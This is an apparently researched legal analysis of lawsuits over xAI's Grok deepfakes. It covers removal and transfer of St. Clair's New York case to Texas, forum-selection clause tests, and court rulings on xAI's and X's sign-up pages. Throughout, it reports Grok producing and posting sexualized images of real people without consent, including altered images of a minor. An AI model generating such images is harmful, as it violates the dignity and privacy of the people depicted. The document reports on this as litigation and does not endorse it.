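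A person is a citizen of the state where she lives and intends to stay, which for St. Clair is New York. A corporation can be a citizen of two states, the one where it is incorporated and the one where it has its principal place of business. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court defined the principal place of business as the company's "nerve center", the place from which its senior officers run it, usually the headquarters. The location of its customers doesn't matter, so xAI is not a citizen of New York just because many New Yorkers use Grok.

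A limited liability company (LLC) is instead a citizen of every state of which its owners are citizens, wherever its own offices are. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a trade secrets case against Xuechen Li describes X.AI Corp. as a Nevada corporation with its principal place of business in Palo Alto, California. Since X.AI Corp. owns all of X.AI LLC, the LLC was a citizen of Nevada and California too. On those facts, X.AI LLC, the lead plaintiff in the Texas suit, was also a citizen of different states from St. Clair.

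X.AI Holdings Corp., the company in the title of the New York case, is xAI's parent and a separate corporation, so it does not inherit xAI's citizenship. xAI had to show only that its parent was incorporated and headquartered in any state other than New York, and no report suggests the parent was based there. xAI's later move into SpaceX does not affect this, because courts look at citizenship when the plaintiff sues and when the defendant removes the case, and both had happened by January 15.

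It was slightly less clear that the case met the $75,000 requirement. The Associated Press reported that St. Clair sought an undisclosed amount, and New York's rules forbid a personal injury plaintiff to state a figure in her complaint. Federal law lets the removing defendant supply one in that situation, and a plausible figure is enough unless the plaintiff contests it. St. Clair would have had difficulty contesting it, because she would have had to argue that her entire claim for compensatory and punitive damages over sexual images of herself was worth $75,000 or less.

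Plaintiffs who want to stay in state court sometimes prevent removal by also suing someone from their own state. If St. Clair had identified a New Yorker who typed one of the requests to Grok and sued that person alongside the company, both sides would have included New Yorkers and there would have been no complete diversity. The title of her case names only the holding company.

### The bar on home-state defendants

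Even with complete diversity, a defendant generally cannot use this ground to remove a case that the plaintiff filed in the defendant's home state. Congress let federal courts hear diversity cases partly to protect outsiders from local prejudice, and a local company does not need that protection. This rule would have helped St. Clair only if xAI's parent were a citizen of New York, but then diversity would have failed anyway.

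The bar could matter more to a user who obeys the clause. The xAI terms in force in January 2026 allowed users to sue in the state courts of Tarrant County, Texas. If a user sued a company there that had its headquarters in Texas, the bar might keep the case in state court.

A home-state defendant may be able to avoid the bar by removing the case quickly. The statute applies the bar to home-state defendants whom the plaintiff has "properly joined and served". In *Gibbons v. Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, read those words literally and allowed a defendant to remove a case before the plaintiff had formally delivered the lawsuit to it. A company that removes within hours, as xAI did, could often avoid the bar this way.

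### The time limit for objecting

A plaintiff who thinks a removal was improper can ask the federal judge to remand the case (send it back to state court). She has 30 days from the notice of removal to raise most objections, including mistakes in the paperwork and, in the Second Circuit, the home-state bar. Thirty days from January 15 was Saturday, February 14, and the following Monday was a federal holiday, so St. Clair had until Tuesday, February 17.

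A party can object at any time that a court lacks subject-matter jurisdiction. If it turned out next year that xAI's parent had been a New York citizen all along, the federal courts would have to give up the case, even if they had already ruled on it.

Press coverage mentions no remand motion by St. Clair, and on the known facts she would have had few grounds for one. Her lawyers published an amended complaint within eight days and turned to opposing the move to Texas. Some plaintiffs seek remand and oppose transfer in the same case. In *Davis v. TikTok Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas addressed an emergency motion for remand and Meta's motion to transfer the case in a single opinion. The order in which a court decides such motions matters because a court without jurisdiction must send the case back and cannot transfer it.

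### What a state judge could have done

St. Clair could still have faced the clause in state court, because New York judges enforce such clauses too. In April 2026 the New York Supreme Court noted in *S2BN Entertainment Corp. vs. Aniara Ltd et al* (2026) that a contract's forum clause can justify dismissing a case on the documents alone. It cited two appeals rulings that had upheld dismissals. The contract in one named Tel Aviv as the forum, and the contract in the other, a case against Amazon, named King County, Washington.

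Removal therefore changed what would happen if St. Clair lost the argument over the clause. After a dismissal, she would have had to file a new case within the time limits, whereas a transferred case continues under a new number. Anthony Trupia's suit against X, for example, was 25-cv-03685 in the Northern District of California and became 4:26-cv-00157 in Texas, according to Counsel Stack.

The transfer did have a drawback for St. Clair, though. The clause let users choose between federal court and the state courts of Tarrant County, but a federal judge can transfer a case only to another federal court. If the judge had dismissed the New York case instead, St. Clair could have made that choice herself. She had started in state court, so she might well have preferred one in Texas too.

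### The January order

Mealey's reported on January 20 that the federal judge, in his first reported order, had denied St. Clair's motion for a temporary restraining order and preliminary injunctive relief against xAI, but had directed the company to show cause why the court should not grant that relief. He also asked why the case should not go to Texas.

A temporary restraining order lasts for days, and a judge can issue one before the other side has answered. A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, so the judge has to hear from both sides first. The judge here probably refused to issue an immediate order and left the longer-term injunction open until xAI had responded. That would not mean he had ruled that St. Clair's claims were weak. No later report mentions an injunction, and if the judge never decided the request, it goes to Texas with the rest of the case.

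Federal judges can raise transfer themselves if both sides get a chance to respond. The Mealey's headline refers to a transfer "bid", which suggests that xAI had already asked for one. Either way, within a week of suing, St. Clair had to explain why her case should not be transferred.

### The transfer order

The court enforced the clause against St. Clair on June 23, 2026, according to PPC Land. Law360's docket page lists Andrew L. Carter Jr. as the assigned judge.

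The only part of the New York court's reasoning that has become public, through the California ruling in Skaggs's case, is that St. Clair conceded she had seen the terms. That concession explains why the New York court had no need to examine xAI's sign-up screens. The court's answer to her argument about scope is not public, but the court must have rejected that argument in some form, because under the Second Circuit's test a clause cannot be used to transfer claims it does not cover.

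### The Second Circuit's four steps

The test comes from *Phillips v. Audio Active Ltd.* (2007). Peter Phillips, the hip-hop producer known as Pete Rock, had signed a recording contract that required legal proceedings arising out of it to be brought in England. He sued in New York instead, claiming breach of contract and also infringement of his copyright in songs that he said the contract did not cover. To decide where each claim belonged, the Second Circuit set out four questions:

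1. Did the company reasonably communicate the clause to the person resisting it?
2. Is the clause mandatory, so that she has to sue in the chosen court, or does it merely permit her to?
3. Does it cover these claims and these parties?
4. If the answer so far is yes, the court presumes that the clause applies. Can she show that enforcing it would be unreasonable or unjust, or that it is invalid because of fraud or overreaching?

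St. Clair's concession settles the first question, though she might not have won on it anyway. *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a man's suit against X in Connecticut, which is also in the Second Circuit. He had signed up through his Google account, and the parties disagreed about which screen he had seen. The court still held that X had reasonably communicated its Texas clause, because the homepage had a bright blue link to the terms.

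The second question, whether the clause is mandatory, is also easy. In *Williams v. X Corp* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama held that X's clause was mandatory because it provided that users' claims would be brought "exclusively" in the Texas courts. xAI's clause uses the same word.

Most of the dispute is over the third question, where *Phillips* helps St. Clair more than the result in her own case might suggest. Phillips had unquestionably signed the contract, but the Second Circuit sent only his contract claim to England, so most of his lawsuit stayed in New York. The court read "arise out of" narrowly and reasoned that his rights in the songs came from copyright law and his authorship, so he did not need the contract to assert them. St. Clair can argue much the same about her negligence and defective design claims, which she would have even if she had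 never heard of xAI's terms.

xAI's June 2025 clause covered "all claims or disputes between You and xAI", not just those arising out of the agreement. The Second Circuit has contrasted "arise out of" with broader phrases such as "relate to". If the November 2025 version kept the June wording, a judge could accept that St. Clair's claims do not arise out of the contract and still find that the clause covers them. She would then need another reason to read the clause narrowly, such as the terms' opening line about "your use of Grok" or the sentence that excludes Grok on X.

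Whether the clause covered xAI was less of an obstacle, because the November terms extended it to affiliates such as the parent company. Even without that change, xAI's position as the parent company would have helped it under *Magi XXI v. Stato della Città del Vaticano* (2013). In that case, the Second Circuit held that a company outside a contract can enforce its forum-selection clause against someone who signed it, if the company is so closely related to the other signatory that enforcement was foreseeable.

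At the fourth step the burden shifts to the plaintiff, who has few grounds for meeting it. Fraud has to concern the clause itself, such as a lie about what it said. Inconvenience has to be severe enough to deprive her of her day in court. St. Clair would struggle to show that, because she has a law firm and is already defending a lawsuit in Texas, though only because xAI sued her there.

New York public policy may have been her best remaining argument, because a state statute has let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves since 2021. But a strong policy against deepfakes is different from a policy that New York courts must hear every case about them, and a Texas court can apply New York law.

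She could also have challenged X's motive for choosing the court. A writer on Transnational Litigation Blog asked in 2024 what a judge should do if X had written its clause to reach sympathetic judges, and knew of no case that had raised the question.

### Why transfer is nearly automatic once the clause is valid

A federal judge uses *Phillips* to decide whether there is a clause to enforce. If there is, the judge applies *Atlantic Marine Construction Co. v. U.S. District Court* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that such clauses control except in unusual cases.

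Atlantic Marine, a Virginia company, hired a Texas subcontractor, J-Crew Management, to help build a child-development center at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. Their contract required disputes to be heard by courts in Norfolk, Virginia. J-Crew sued in Texas over payment, and the trial judge refused to move the case, partly because most witnesses were in Texas and could not easily be made to travel. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he had used the wrong test.

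In an ordinary transfer dispute, the judge weighs the plaintiff's choice of court, the convenience of the parties and their witnesses, and the public interest. When a contract has a valid clause choosing the court, the judge gives the plaintiff's choice no weight, and the plaintiff has to explain why the case should not move. The judge must also treat the private interests, such as cost and distance, as entirely favoring the court named in the contract, because the parties settled those when they made it. That leaves only the public interest, which includes how busy the two courts are, whether a local dispute should be decided locally, and the value of having judges apply the law they know. The Supreme Court said these considerations would rarely outweigh a clause.

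Without the forum-selection clause, a judge weighing convenience would have had little reason to choose the Northern District of Texas, because neither side has much connection to it. St. Clair lives in New York and says she was harmed there. X.AI Corp. gave Palo Alto as its principal place of business, and X's headquarters are in Bastrop, which is in a different federal district of Texas. Under *Atlantic Marine*, almost none of this counts once there is a clause. She could still argue that New York has an interest in protecting a New Yorker, but nearly every plaintiff who sues at home can say that about her own state, so it would not make her case exceptional.

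The Supreme Court assumed in *Atlantic Marine* that the forum-selection clause was valid, so a judge gives such a clause this weight only after it passes the *Phillips* test.

### The petition to the Second Circuit

A party usually can't appeal a transfer ruling right away because it isn't a final judgment. St. Clair instead asked the Second Circuit for mandamus, an order correcting a lower court before the case ends. She needed to show that she had no other adequate remedy, that her right to relief was "clear and indisputable", and that the appeals court should use its discretion to step in. *Atlantic Marine* reached the Supreme Court after the construction company likewise sought mandamus over a judge's refusal to transfer the case.

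She has a better chance of meeting the first requirement than it might seem. If she waits for a final judgment in Texas, her appeal goes to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which generally will not review a transfer order made by a judge in New York. The second requirement is much harder to meet. She must show that the trial judge's reading of the clause is clearly wrong, not just that hers is better, and the clause's wording, "all claims or disputes", reasonably supports his reading.

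She also asked the trial judge to pause the transfer while the petition was pending. Timing mattered because, under the Manhattan court's local rules, the clerk normally sends a transferred case to the new court after seven days. Once a court in another region has the file, the first region's appeals court can lose its power to review the transfer, although a petition filed beforehand may preserve that power.

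The judge refused. Mealey's reported on July 8 that he found St. Clair had failed to show that her petition was likely to succeed. That finding adds little to the transfer order itself, because mandamus has a very high bar and the judge was predicting the outcome of a challenge to his own order. But the refusal left the case free to go to Texas unless the Second Circuit stepped in. No published report gives the Second Circuit's decision on the petition.

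### What the move may change

The distance adds less cost for someone already defending a case in the same district. A federal judge there could also hear the two lawsuits together if they overlap enough. The transfer order does not by itself assign the New York case to Reed O'Connor, the judge in the Texas suit.

A less obvious change is in how the court decides which state's law applies. A federal court hearing a state-law claim uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. When a case is transferred for convenience, the new court applies the original state's rules, so that a defendant cannot change the governing law by moving the case. *Atlantic Marine* made an exception for plaintiffs who sue in breach of a valid forum-selection clause. In their cases, the new court does not apply the original state's rules. The Supreme Court reasoned that a plaintiff who "flouts" her contractual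 obligation should not gain a legal advantage from doing so.

The Texas court will therefore probably use Texas choice-of-law rules, which can lead it to apply another state's law. Texas judges decide, issue by issue, which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. They consider where the injury and the conduct took place, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centered. New York judges compare the states' interests in having their own law apply, and look especially at where the wrong occurred and where the parties live. The two methods often lead to the same state's law. St. Clair lives in New York and says she was harmed there, so she has a good argument for New York law on most of her claims, even in a Texas court.

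Punitive damages show what is at stake if she loses that argument. Texas generally caps them at $200,000 or a figure based on the plaintiff's other losses, whichever is greater. The figure is twice her economic losses plus her non-economic losses, with the non-economic part limited to $750,000. Suppose a jury found that St. Clair had lost no income but had suffered $1 million worth of distress. The most she could usually receive in punitive damages under Texas law would be $750,000. New York has no fixed cap of this kind, although the Constitution limits extreme awards everywhere. (All of this assumes that she gets past the ban on punitive damages in xAI's terms.)

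On questions of federal law, including how far Section 230 reaches, the Texas court will follow the Fifth Circuit. Leaving New York may not hurt St. Clair much on Section 230. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, tried a product liability theory in New York on behalf of Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send strangers to Herrick's door. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of that case in 2019, largely because the harmful content came from another user, though its short order does not bind later panels. St. Clair can argue in either court that Grok made the pictures itself.

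## How other courts have ruled on the Texas clauses

Federal judges have usually enforced X's Texas clause against X users. xAI has had less success with its own terms. Two judges in California refused to hold Grok users to them because the notice on the sign-up page was too easy to miss. In a lawsuit over Grok deepfakes much like St. Clair's, a third California judge declined to send the case to Texas.

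In each case, the company could enforce the clause only if the user had agreed to the terms and the clause covered the claim. Most of the rulings depended on whether the user had agreed, and St. Clair conceded much of that point when she said she had seen the terms.

| Case | Court and date | Terms | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams v. X Corp. | S.D. Alabama, October 1, 2025 | X | Transferred | User relied on the terms himself |
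| Eliza Labs v. X Corp. | N.D. California, October 27, 2025 | X | Transferred | Plaintiffs conceded seeing the terms |
| Doe v. X Corp. | N.D. California, November 6, 2025 | X | Transferred | Visible links and a month of notice |
| Trupia v. X Corp. | N.D. California, February 11, 2026 | X | Transferred | No opposition |
| St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings | S.D. New York, June 23, 2026 | Not reported | Transferred | She conceded seeing the terms |
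| Skaggs v. X.AI | N.D. California, August 13, 2026 | xAI | Stayed in California | Notice too faint |
| San Jose class action | N.D. California, September 28, 2026 | X | Stayed in California | Not reported |
| Chen v. X Corp. | S.D. New York, October 15, 2026 | X | Transferred | Sign-up link and "Got It" click |
| Rose v. X.AI | N.D. California, October 22, 2026 | xAI (arbitration clause) | Stayed in court | Notice too faint |

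### How a click becomes a contract

Courts sort online contracts by what users must do to accept them. With a clickwrap, the user has to tick a box or press a button to accept the terms, and courts routinely enforce these contracts. With a browsewrap, the site just links to its terms and treats anyone who uses the site as having agreed, and courts rarely enforce that. A sign-in wrap is in between. The page has a link to the terms and a notice that another step, such as creating an account, counts as agreement.

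A user who has actually seen the terms can't object that the link to them was too small. Under California law, the terms bind other users only if the site gives "reasonably conspicuous notice" of them and the user does something that clearly shows agreement. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated this test in August in a case about the alarm company SimpliSafe.

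Judges decide whether a notice is conspicuous by looking at the kind of transaction and the design of the page. Someone opening an account she expects to use for years has more reason to expect terms than someone making a single purchase. The relevant design features include the size and color of the text, whether a link looks like a link, and how close the notice is to the button the user presses.

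### Transfers under the X terms

Eliza Labs, which makes software for building AI agents that operate on X, sued X in August 2025, accusing it of blocking competition. MLex's *X seeks transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reported that X argued its terms covered every claim in the case. The judge found that Eliza Labs had agreed to the Texas clause, according to Perlman (2025) in *X Gets AI Developer's Deplatforming Case Sent To Texas*. The judge probably reached that finding easily, since the plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms. Their remaining argument was that Texas would be too burdensome, but they failed to show the "grave inconvenience" needed to override a valid clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).

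Doe v. X Corp. is a better test of whether X's users agree to its terms, because the court examined how X had notified them. According to PPC Land's account of a later ruling, the links to the terms were blue and sat between the buttons. X had also displayed a banner about its new terms for a month before they took effect, and the press had covered the change. The judge enforced the clause. Two weeks later, in Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp., the court ruled against another user in a case involving a page with the same blue links between the buttons.

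Anthony Trupia's case adds much less. He did not oppose X's motion, and Judge Noël Wise followed Doe in a short order, the Northern District of California's *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp* (2026). Trupia's complaint did call the clause unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, because X had imposed it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and it favored one side. Wise dismissed this as conclusory, since he had not explained which terms were unfair or why. (Her order bears the date February 11, 2025, which must be a misprint for 2026, because Doe was decided in November 2025.)

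Keith Williams, who sued X in Alabama over a data breach, also made it easy for the company to prove that he had agreed to its terms. Representing himself, he alleged that he had kept his side of the contract "by adhering to Defendant's terms of service". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama took this as a concession that he had agreed to them, and he could hardly deny being bound by a contract he was suing under.

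The other case in which a court examined how X gave notice was brought by Chen, the New York user who sued over his terminated account. When he signed up, a blue, underlined link to the terms appeared near the "Create My Account" button. The terms allowed X to change them and treated continued use after notice of a change as acceptance. On October 21, 2024, about three weeks before the Texas clause took effect, Chen clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about the update. He did not dispute the link or the click. Goldman, who shows the screenshot to his internet law students and mocks it, points out that nothing in the pop-up told users that clicking the button meant agreeing to anything.

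### Skaggs v. X.AI

Austin Skaggs created a Grok account in September 2025 and used it into 2026 to ask about his finances, investments, health and business projects. On May 14, 2026, he filed a proposed class action in San Jose, alleging that xAI had disclosed private information to third parties in violation of federal and California privacy law. A week later, xAI asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to send the case to Texas.

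xAI relied on two versions of its terms, from 2025 and April 2026, and on two screens. Skaggs had seen the sign-up screen before the 2026 version existed, so that screen could at most have bound him directly to the 2025 clause. xAI also said he agreed to the terms again whenever he typed a query on the chat screen, which could have bound him to the 2026 clause.

PPC Land describes the sign-up screen as a black page with the xAI logo at the top left and "Create your account" in large white type. Below that were four oval buttons for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Under the Google button was the line "Already have an account? Sign in." After a stretch of empty space, gray text at the very bottom said that by continuing, users agreed to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy. The names of the two documents were white and underlined.

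xAI called this notice "a prominent banner" directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman disagreed about both the prominence and the position. A person signing up picks one of the four buttons and has no further use for the other three. Even someone who picks the lowest button next meets a line for people who already have accounts, which does not apply to her, and she would probably stop reading there.

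Freeman also found xAI's argument about the colors unconvincing. xAI stressed the contrast between the link's white text and the black background, but a user has to tell the link apart from the words next to it, which were light gray. Other white text on the page, such as the heading, was not clickable, so white did not signal a link. The only colorful thing on the screen was Google's logo, near the center, which would draw the eye away from the notice.

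On the chat screen, the box for typing a question was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between. The notice read, "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy." xAI described it as "directly beneath the query box", which Freeman called "patently untrue". The links were also not underlined, so users could recognize them only by the difference between white and light gray.

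xAI did win some points. Skaggs argued that the chat screen was a browsewrap, but Freeman classed it as a sign-in wrap because a visitor who sent no message would not have agreed to anything. She also thought he should have expected terms. Nobody needs an account to use Grok, and he had made one anyway and returned to it repeatedly with sensitive questions. But expecting terms to exist somewhere is not the same as getting conspicuous notice of them. Without that notice, she held, he could not have unambiguously agreed to either version.

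xAI cited five earlier decisions enforcing its own clause or X's, including the one against St. Clair. Freeman distinguished all five from the case before her. The plaintiffs in Eliza Labs and St. Clair had conceded that they saw the terms, the links in Doe and Taddeo-Waite were blue and better placed, and the Alabama court in Williams had not analyzed whether a contract was formed. Quoting the Ninth Circuit, she also cautioned that there is no "checklist for website designers" and that small differences in design can change the result.

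### Goldman's reading

Goldman thinks xAI lost because of a sign-up page it could easily have fixed. On the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, he calls Freeman's treatment of the sign-up buttons "tricky but important". He reads it as treating a line of text that does not apply to a new user as a visual barrier, so anything below that line is treated as if it were not there. xAI could have avoided this by putting its notice above the buttons, though requiring a second click to accept the terms would have been better still.

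He attributes the result largely to Chabolla v. ClassPass, a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that made judges examine sign-in wraps more strictly. He writes that xAI's page was "possibly marginally passable" before that ruling and is now clearly deficient. Whether the terms bind a user can therefore depend on when and where the lawsuit is filed, and the same page might have bound her a few years earlier.

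Goldman is less sure about parts of the reasoning. Freeman faulted the notice for being outside the user's "natural flow", but Goldman says courts have yet to clarify that phrase. He also seems amused by the idea that empty space can hide a notice. He has little sympathy for Skaggs, since he thinks anyone who chooses to use Grok heavily should know to be careful.

Rob Freund, a lawyer who advises brands on marketing, similarly wrote that with a required checkbox, "there would have been no need to get into these design minutiae," according to PPC Land.

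### The same screen in another courtroom

Ten weeks after Skaggs, Judge Wise applied the same reasoning to Devin Rose, the SuperGrok subscriber. The same judge sent Trupia's case to Texas, so xAI can't easily attribute the different outcomes to a judge's dislike of terms of service. Trupia never contested X's terms, while Rose argued that he had no conspicuous notice of xAI's.

Rose signed up by email, using the second of the four buttons. Bot Mutiny reported that Wise found the rest of the page "superfluous" to him once he had pressed it. xAI argued that its page was uncluttered and that a reasonable user would see the whole column. Wise accepted that an uncluttered page can help users notice the terms, but in the cases xAI cited, users had also had to acknowledge them explicitly. In a footnote, she added that a notice at the edge of a computer screen is harder to spot than one on a phone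 because there is more screen to search.

Goldman thinks the precedents are less decisive than Wise suggested. He also noticed a flaw that she did not expressly address. Under the notice, people agreed to the terms "by continuing", but the page had no button with that label, only buttons to "sign up with" a service. That mismatch could be enough to defeat the contract under two recent Ninth Circuit rulings.

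Courts outside California also reject notices that are hard to see. A company called Zeus offered subscriptions through two large red buttons, with a link to its terms in smaller gray text below and no acknowledgment checkbox. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, refused to hold a user to the arbitration clause in those terms, according to Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026). xAI's page closely resembles Zeus's, except that its buttons were not red.

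### The San Jose class action over Grok deepfakes

The California case most like St. Clair's is a proposed class action before Judge P. Casey Pitts in San Jose. Its claims include design defects, manufacturing defects, negligence and public nuisance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. St. Clair made the same four claims. The class action plaintiffs add claims under California law, including defamation and the use of their likenesses.

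Four people are suing under pseudonyms, and three of them use X. KQED reports that a South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2, 2026, and found the next day that Grok had made a sexualized image of her from it and posted it publicly. Ohio Doe posted a photograph on January 1 and alleges that Grok made and posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. New Jersey Doe, a man, posted a shirtless photograph on January 4 and found two altered images the next day. All three complained to X about the images.

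No one alleges that the fourth plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, uses X. On February 26 she learned that her father had been arrested on charges related to child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he had used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor so that the two of them appeared to have just had sex. Those images were not shared on X.

xAI asked Pitts to send the case to Texas under the X terms. It said that each of the three X users had clicked "Got it" on an update notice twice and had kept using X through June, which the terms treat as consent. It also pointed out that three judges in the same district had already enforced the clause. If those were the judges in Eliza Labs, Doe and Trupia, that record is weaker than it sounds, because the Eliza Labs plaintiffs conceded seeing the terms and Trupia did not respond to the motion.

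The plaintiffs' lawyers challenged xAI's evidence, saying the company had produced no screenshot of either of its sign-up screens and had not specified which screen each plaintiff had seen.

On September 28, 2026, Pitts refused to transfer or pause the case, Law360 reported. xAI had wanted a pause during related criminal proceedings. Pitts's reasons have not been reported, which limits what other plaintiffs can take from the ruling. He could have found that the three users never agreed to the clause, that it did not cover their claims, or that Roe's presence was a reason to keep the case together. Only the first would mean he agreed with Freeman and Wise.

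### How account history changes the answer

The four plaintiffs in San Jose show why two people with the same complaint about Grok can have very different chances of keeping their lawsuits out of Texas.

New Jersey Doe opened his account in March 2009, when X was still Twitter. The terms he accepted had no Texas clause, and his lawyers say they also had no provision binding users to future revisions. If they are right, xAI has to show that he made a new agreement later, and it would have to rely mostly on his "Got it" clicks and his continued use of X.

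Chen's case was easier for X because his original terms allowed changes and warned him that continued use would count as acceptance. His click on "Got It" only had to show that he knew about the update. New Jersey Doe's click has to show that he accepted a new contract. Goldman's objection to the pop-up is stronger in Doe's case because pressing "Got It" acknowledges a message, but it is less clear that it also accepts a contract.

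Companies can also struggle to prove what users agreed to when they opened old accounts. In the Northern District of California's *Dawson v. Target Corporation* (2025), Target tried to show that a customer had agreed to arbitration when he opened an account in 2014. It offered a record of its sign-up screens as they had looked since October 2022, but the judge held that this could not prove what someone had agreed to eight years earlier. A company relying on a 2009 sign-up would likewise need evidence of what its page looked like that year.

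Even when a contract allows changes, a court may not enforce it. In Trimble v. Entrata, decided two days before Skaggs, tenants had ticked a box accepting a rent-payment website's terms. The terms let the company change them without telling anyone, and bound users to the latest version as soon as they visited the site. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, the Carolinas and West Virginia, refused to enforce the arbitration clause. A majority of the judges called the company's promise to arbitrate illusory because the company could escape it at any time. Goldman, on Technology & Marketing Law Blog, calls a provision that allows changes without actual notice "toxic" for the whole contract.

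X is better protected against this objection. Its terms, as the judge in Chen described them, made acceptance depend on notice of the change, and X gave that notice through banners and pop-ups. Trimble was also decided under Maryland law, so a court in California or New York would not have to follow it.

| The plaintiff's history | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Opened an X account after November 15, 2024 | The sign-up page gave enough notice of terms that already had the Texas clause |
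| Opened one earlier, under terms that allowed changes | She had notice of the new terms and kept using X or clicked to accept |
| Opened one in 2009, under terms with no such provision | He made a new agreement later, through a click or continued use |
| Has only a Grok account | xAI's own pages gave enough notice, which two judges have rejected |
| Has no account | Some reason to bind her to a contract she never made |

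Roe belongs in the last row, since any contract her father made with xAI would not normally bind her. Courts sometimes apply a forum-selection clause to people or companies that did not sign the contract. In the Northern District of California's *Media Matters for America v. X Corp* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria held X's foreign affiliates to X's clause because the terms gave them benefits, such as limits on their liability, and their lawsuits were closely related to a user's activity on the platform.

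Roe has claimed no benefit from her father's contract. If xAI tried to bind her to its Texas clause, her father, whom she accuses of making the images, would in effect have chosen the court where she could sue over them. A judge seems unlikely to accept that. Without the clause, xAI would have to argue that a Texas court is more convenient, even though X.AI Corp.'s principal place of business, Palo Alto, is in the same federal district as San Jose.

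### When the terms change after the dispute begins

The Media Matters case also shows how a company's own drafting can defeat an updated clause. X's companies had sued Media Matters, a media watchdog, in several countries over its use of screenshots of ads on the platform. Media Matters responded by suing in California, arguing that X's terms had required those lawsuits to be filed there. By then X had changed its clause to name Texas, and Media Matters had accepted the new terms.

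Chhabria still applied the old California clause. He accepted that a company that moves its headquarters can update its terms to bring lawsuits closer to its new home. But the old clause covered disputes related to "these Terms", meaning the old contract, which Media Matters accused X of breaking. The new terms did not help X because X had specified in them that they were not retroactive.

X's terms of January 15, 2026, which cover pending disputes and past conduct, look designed to close that gap. But they apply only if a user accepts them, and a judge may be reluctant to treat a click on "Got it" as consent to move a lawsuit the user has already filed. The San Jose plaintiffs' objection to terms changed during their case is partly about consent.

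### Whether the clause covers the claim

Judges have read X's clause broadly once satisfied that a user agreed to it. Williams sued for negligence as well as breach of contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama held that the clause covered both because the words "all disputes related to these Terms or the Services" were not limited to contract claims. In Eliza Labs, antitrust claims went to Texas.

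In Media Matters, Chhabria used a Ninth Circuit test under which a dispute relates to an agreement if the two have some "logical or causal connection", even if the dispute does not grow out of the contract. That test is broader than the Second Circuit's reading of "arise out of" in the Pete Rock case, so St. Clair's argument about scope would be harder to win in California.

St. Clair can still argue that these cases differ from hers, which she says arises from the actions of strangers. Williams alleged that his own use of X had exposed his data, and the lawsuits against Media Matters concerned screenshots that its employee had taken while using the platform. In both disputes, the claims arose from the activity of the person who had accepted the terms.

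However, the November 2024 clause in the X terms, which the Alabama court quoted in full, expressly includes disputes arising from "other users' and third parties' use of the Services" and from content they make available. The clause was in force in early January 2026, when the San Jose plaintiffs found the altered images. The argument that other people typed the requests is therefore weaker for someone bound by the X terms than for someone bound by the older xAI terms, which had no such wording in June 2025.

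Doe v. X Corp. may be an example of a court applying the clause to what another user did. Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al* lists a case in the Northern District of Texas, brought by an OnlyFans creator after someone shared his photographs on X. It appears to be the same lawsuit after its transfer. If so, a judge sent his claim to Texas because he had an X account, although the claim was over intimate images that someone else had posted. The Texas court dismissed the case in February 2026, finding that the images had not been "produced" by fraud or misrepresentation, which the law he sued under required for damages.

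### Which differences matter for St. Clair

St. Clair differs from Skaggs and Rose mainly in her concession. It also distinguishes her from the San Jose plaintiffs, who made xAI prove what each of them had agreed to.

It also matters which company's terms apply, because X and xAI presented theirs on different screens. Courts have accepted X's blue links but have twice rejected xAI's white links on a black page. Without the concession, St. Clair would have wanted the dispute to be about the xAI terms, as the company's Texas complaint suggests it is, and would have asked for evidence of the page she saw. If she had signed up for Grok through the same page as Rose, she would have had a good argument in California.

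It might have been weaker in New York. The judge in Chen wrote that courts in the Second Circuit have "frequently" upheld sign-up pages like X's, and those courts are not bound by Skaggs or Rose. But xAI's page is worse than X's, so Chen would not have settled the matter either.

The nature of the injury explains much less about where the cases are heard. The San Jose plaintiffs complain of the same kind of images, made by Grok in the same weeks, and bring several of the same claims as St. Clair. Their case is still in California, while the New York court ordered hers to Texas.

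### Appeals

Goldman expected xAI to challenge Skaggs on appeal. The company would have to ask the appeals court for mandamus or wait until the case ends, as with an order granting a transfer. The same is true of Pitts's refusal to transfer the San Jose class action. No appeal in either case had been reported by early December 2026.

xAI can appeal sooner in Rose, because federal law allows an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to order arbitration. The Ninth Circuit could then rule on the sign-up page that Freeman and Wise both found inadequate. Its recent decisions are not encouraging for xAI. In November 2026 it refused to let the lending site LendingTree force a case into arbitration, because the site's design had prevented "mutual assent", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. In August, though, it reversed part of a ruling that had denied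 SimpliSafe arbitration.

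## Whether suing in New York can be a breach that costs damages

When a user sues in a court other than the one named in a forum-selection clause, the company can ask a judge to move or dismiss the case, as xAI did successfully in New York. Much less commonly, a company treats the filing itself as a breach of contract and seeks damages, as xAI does in its Texas suit.

xAI did not have to show that St. Clair's choice of court had caused it a loss to get the transfer, but it must prove a loss to recover damages, as in any ordinary contract claim. The obvious loss is what it paid its lawyers, but American courts usually leave each side to pay its own legal fees.

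### St. Clair's motion and xAI's reply

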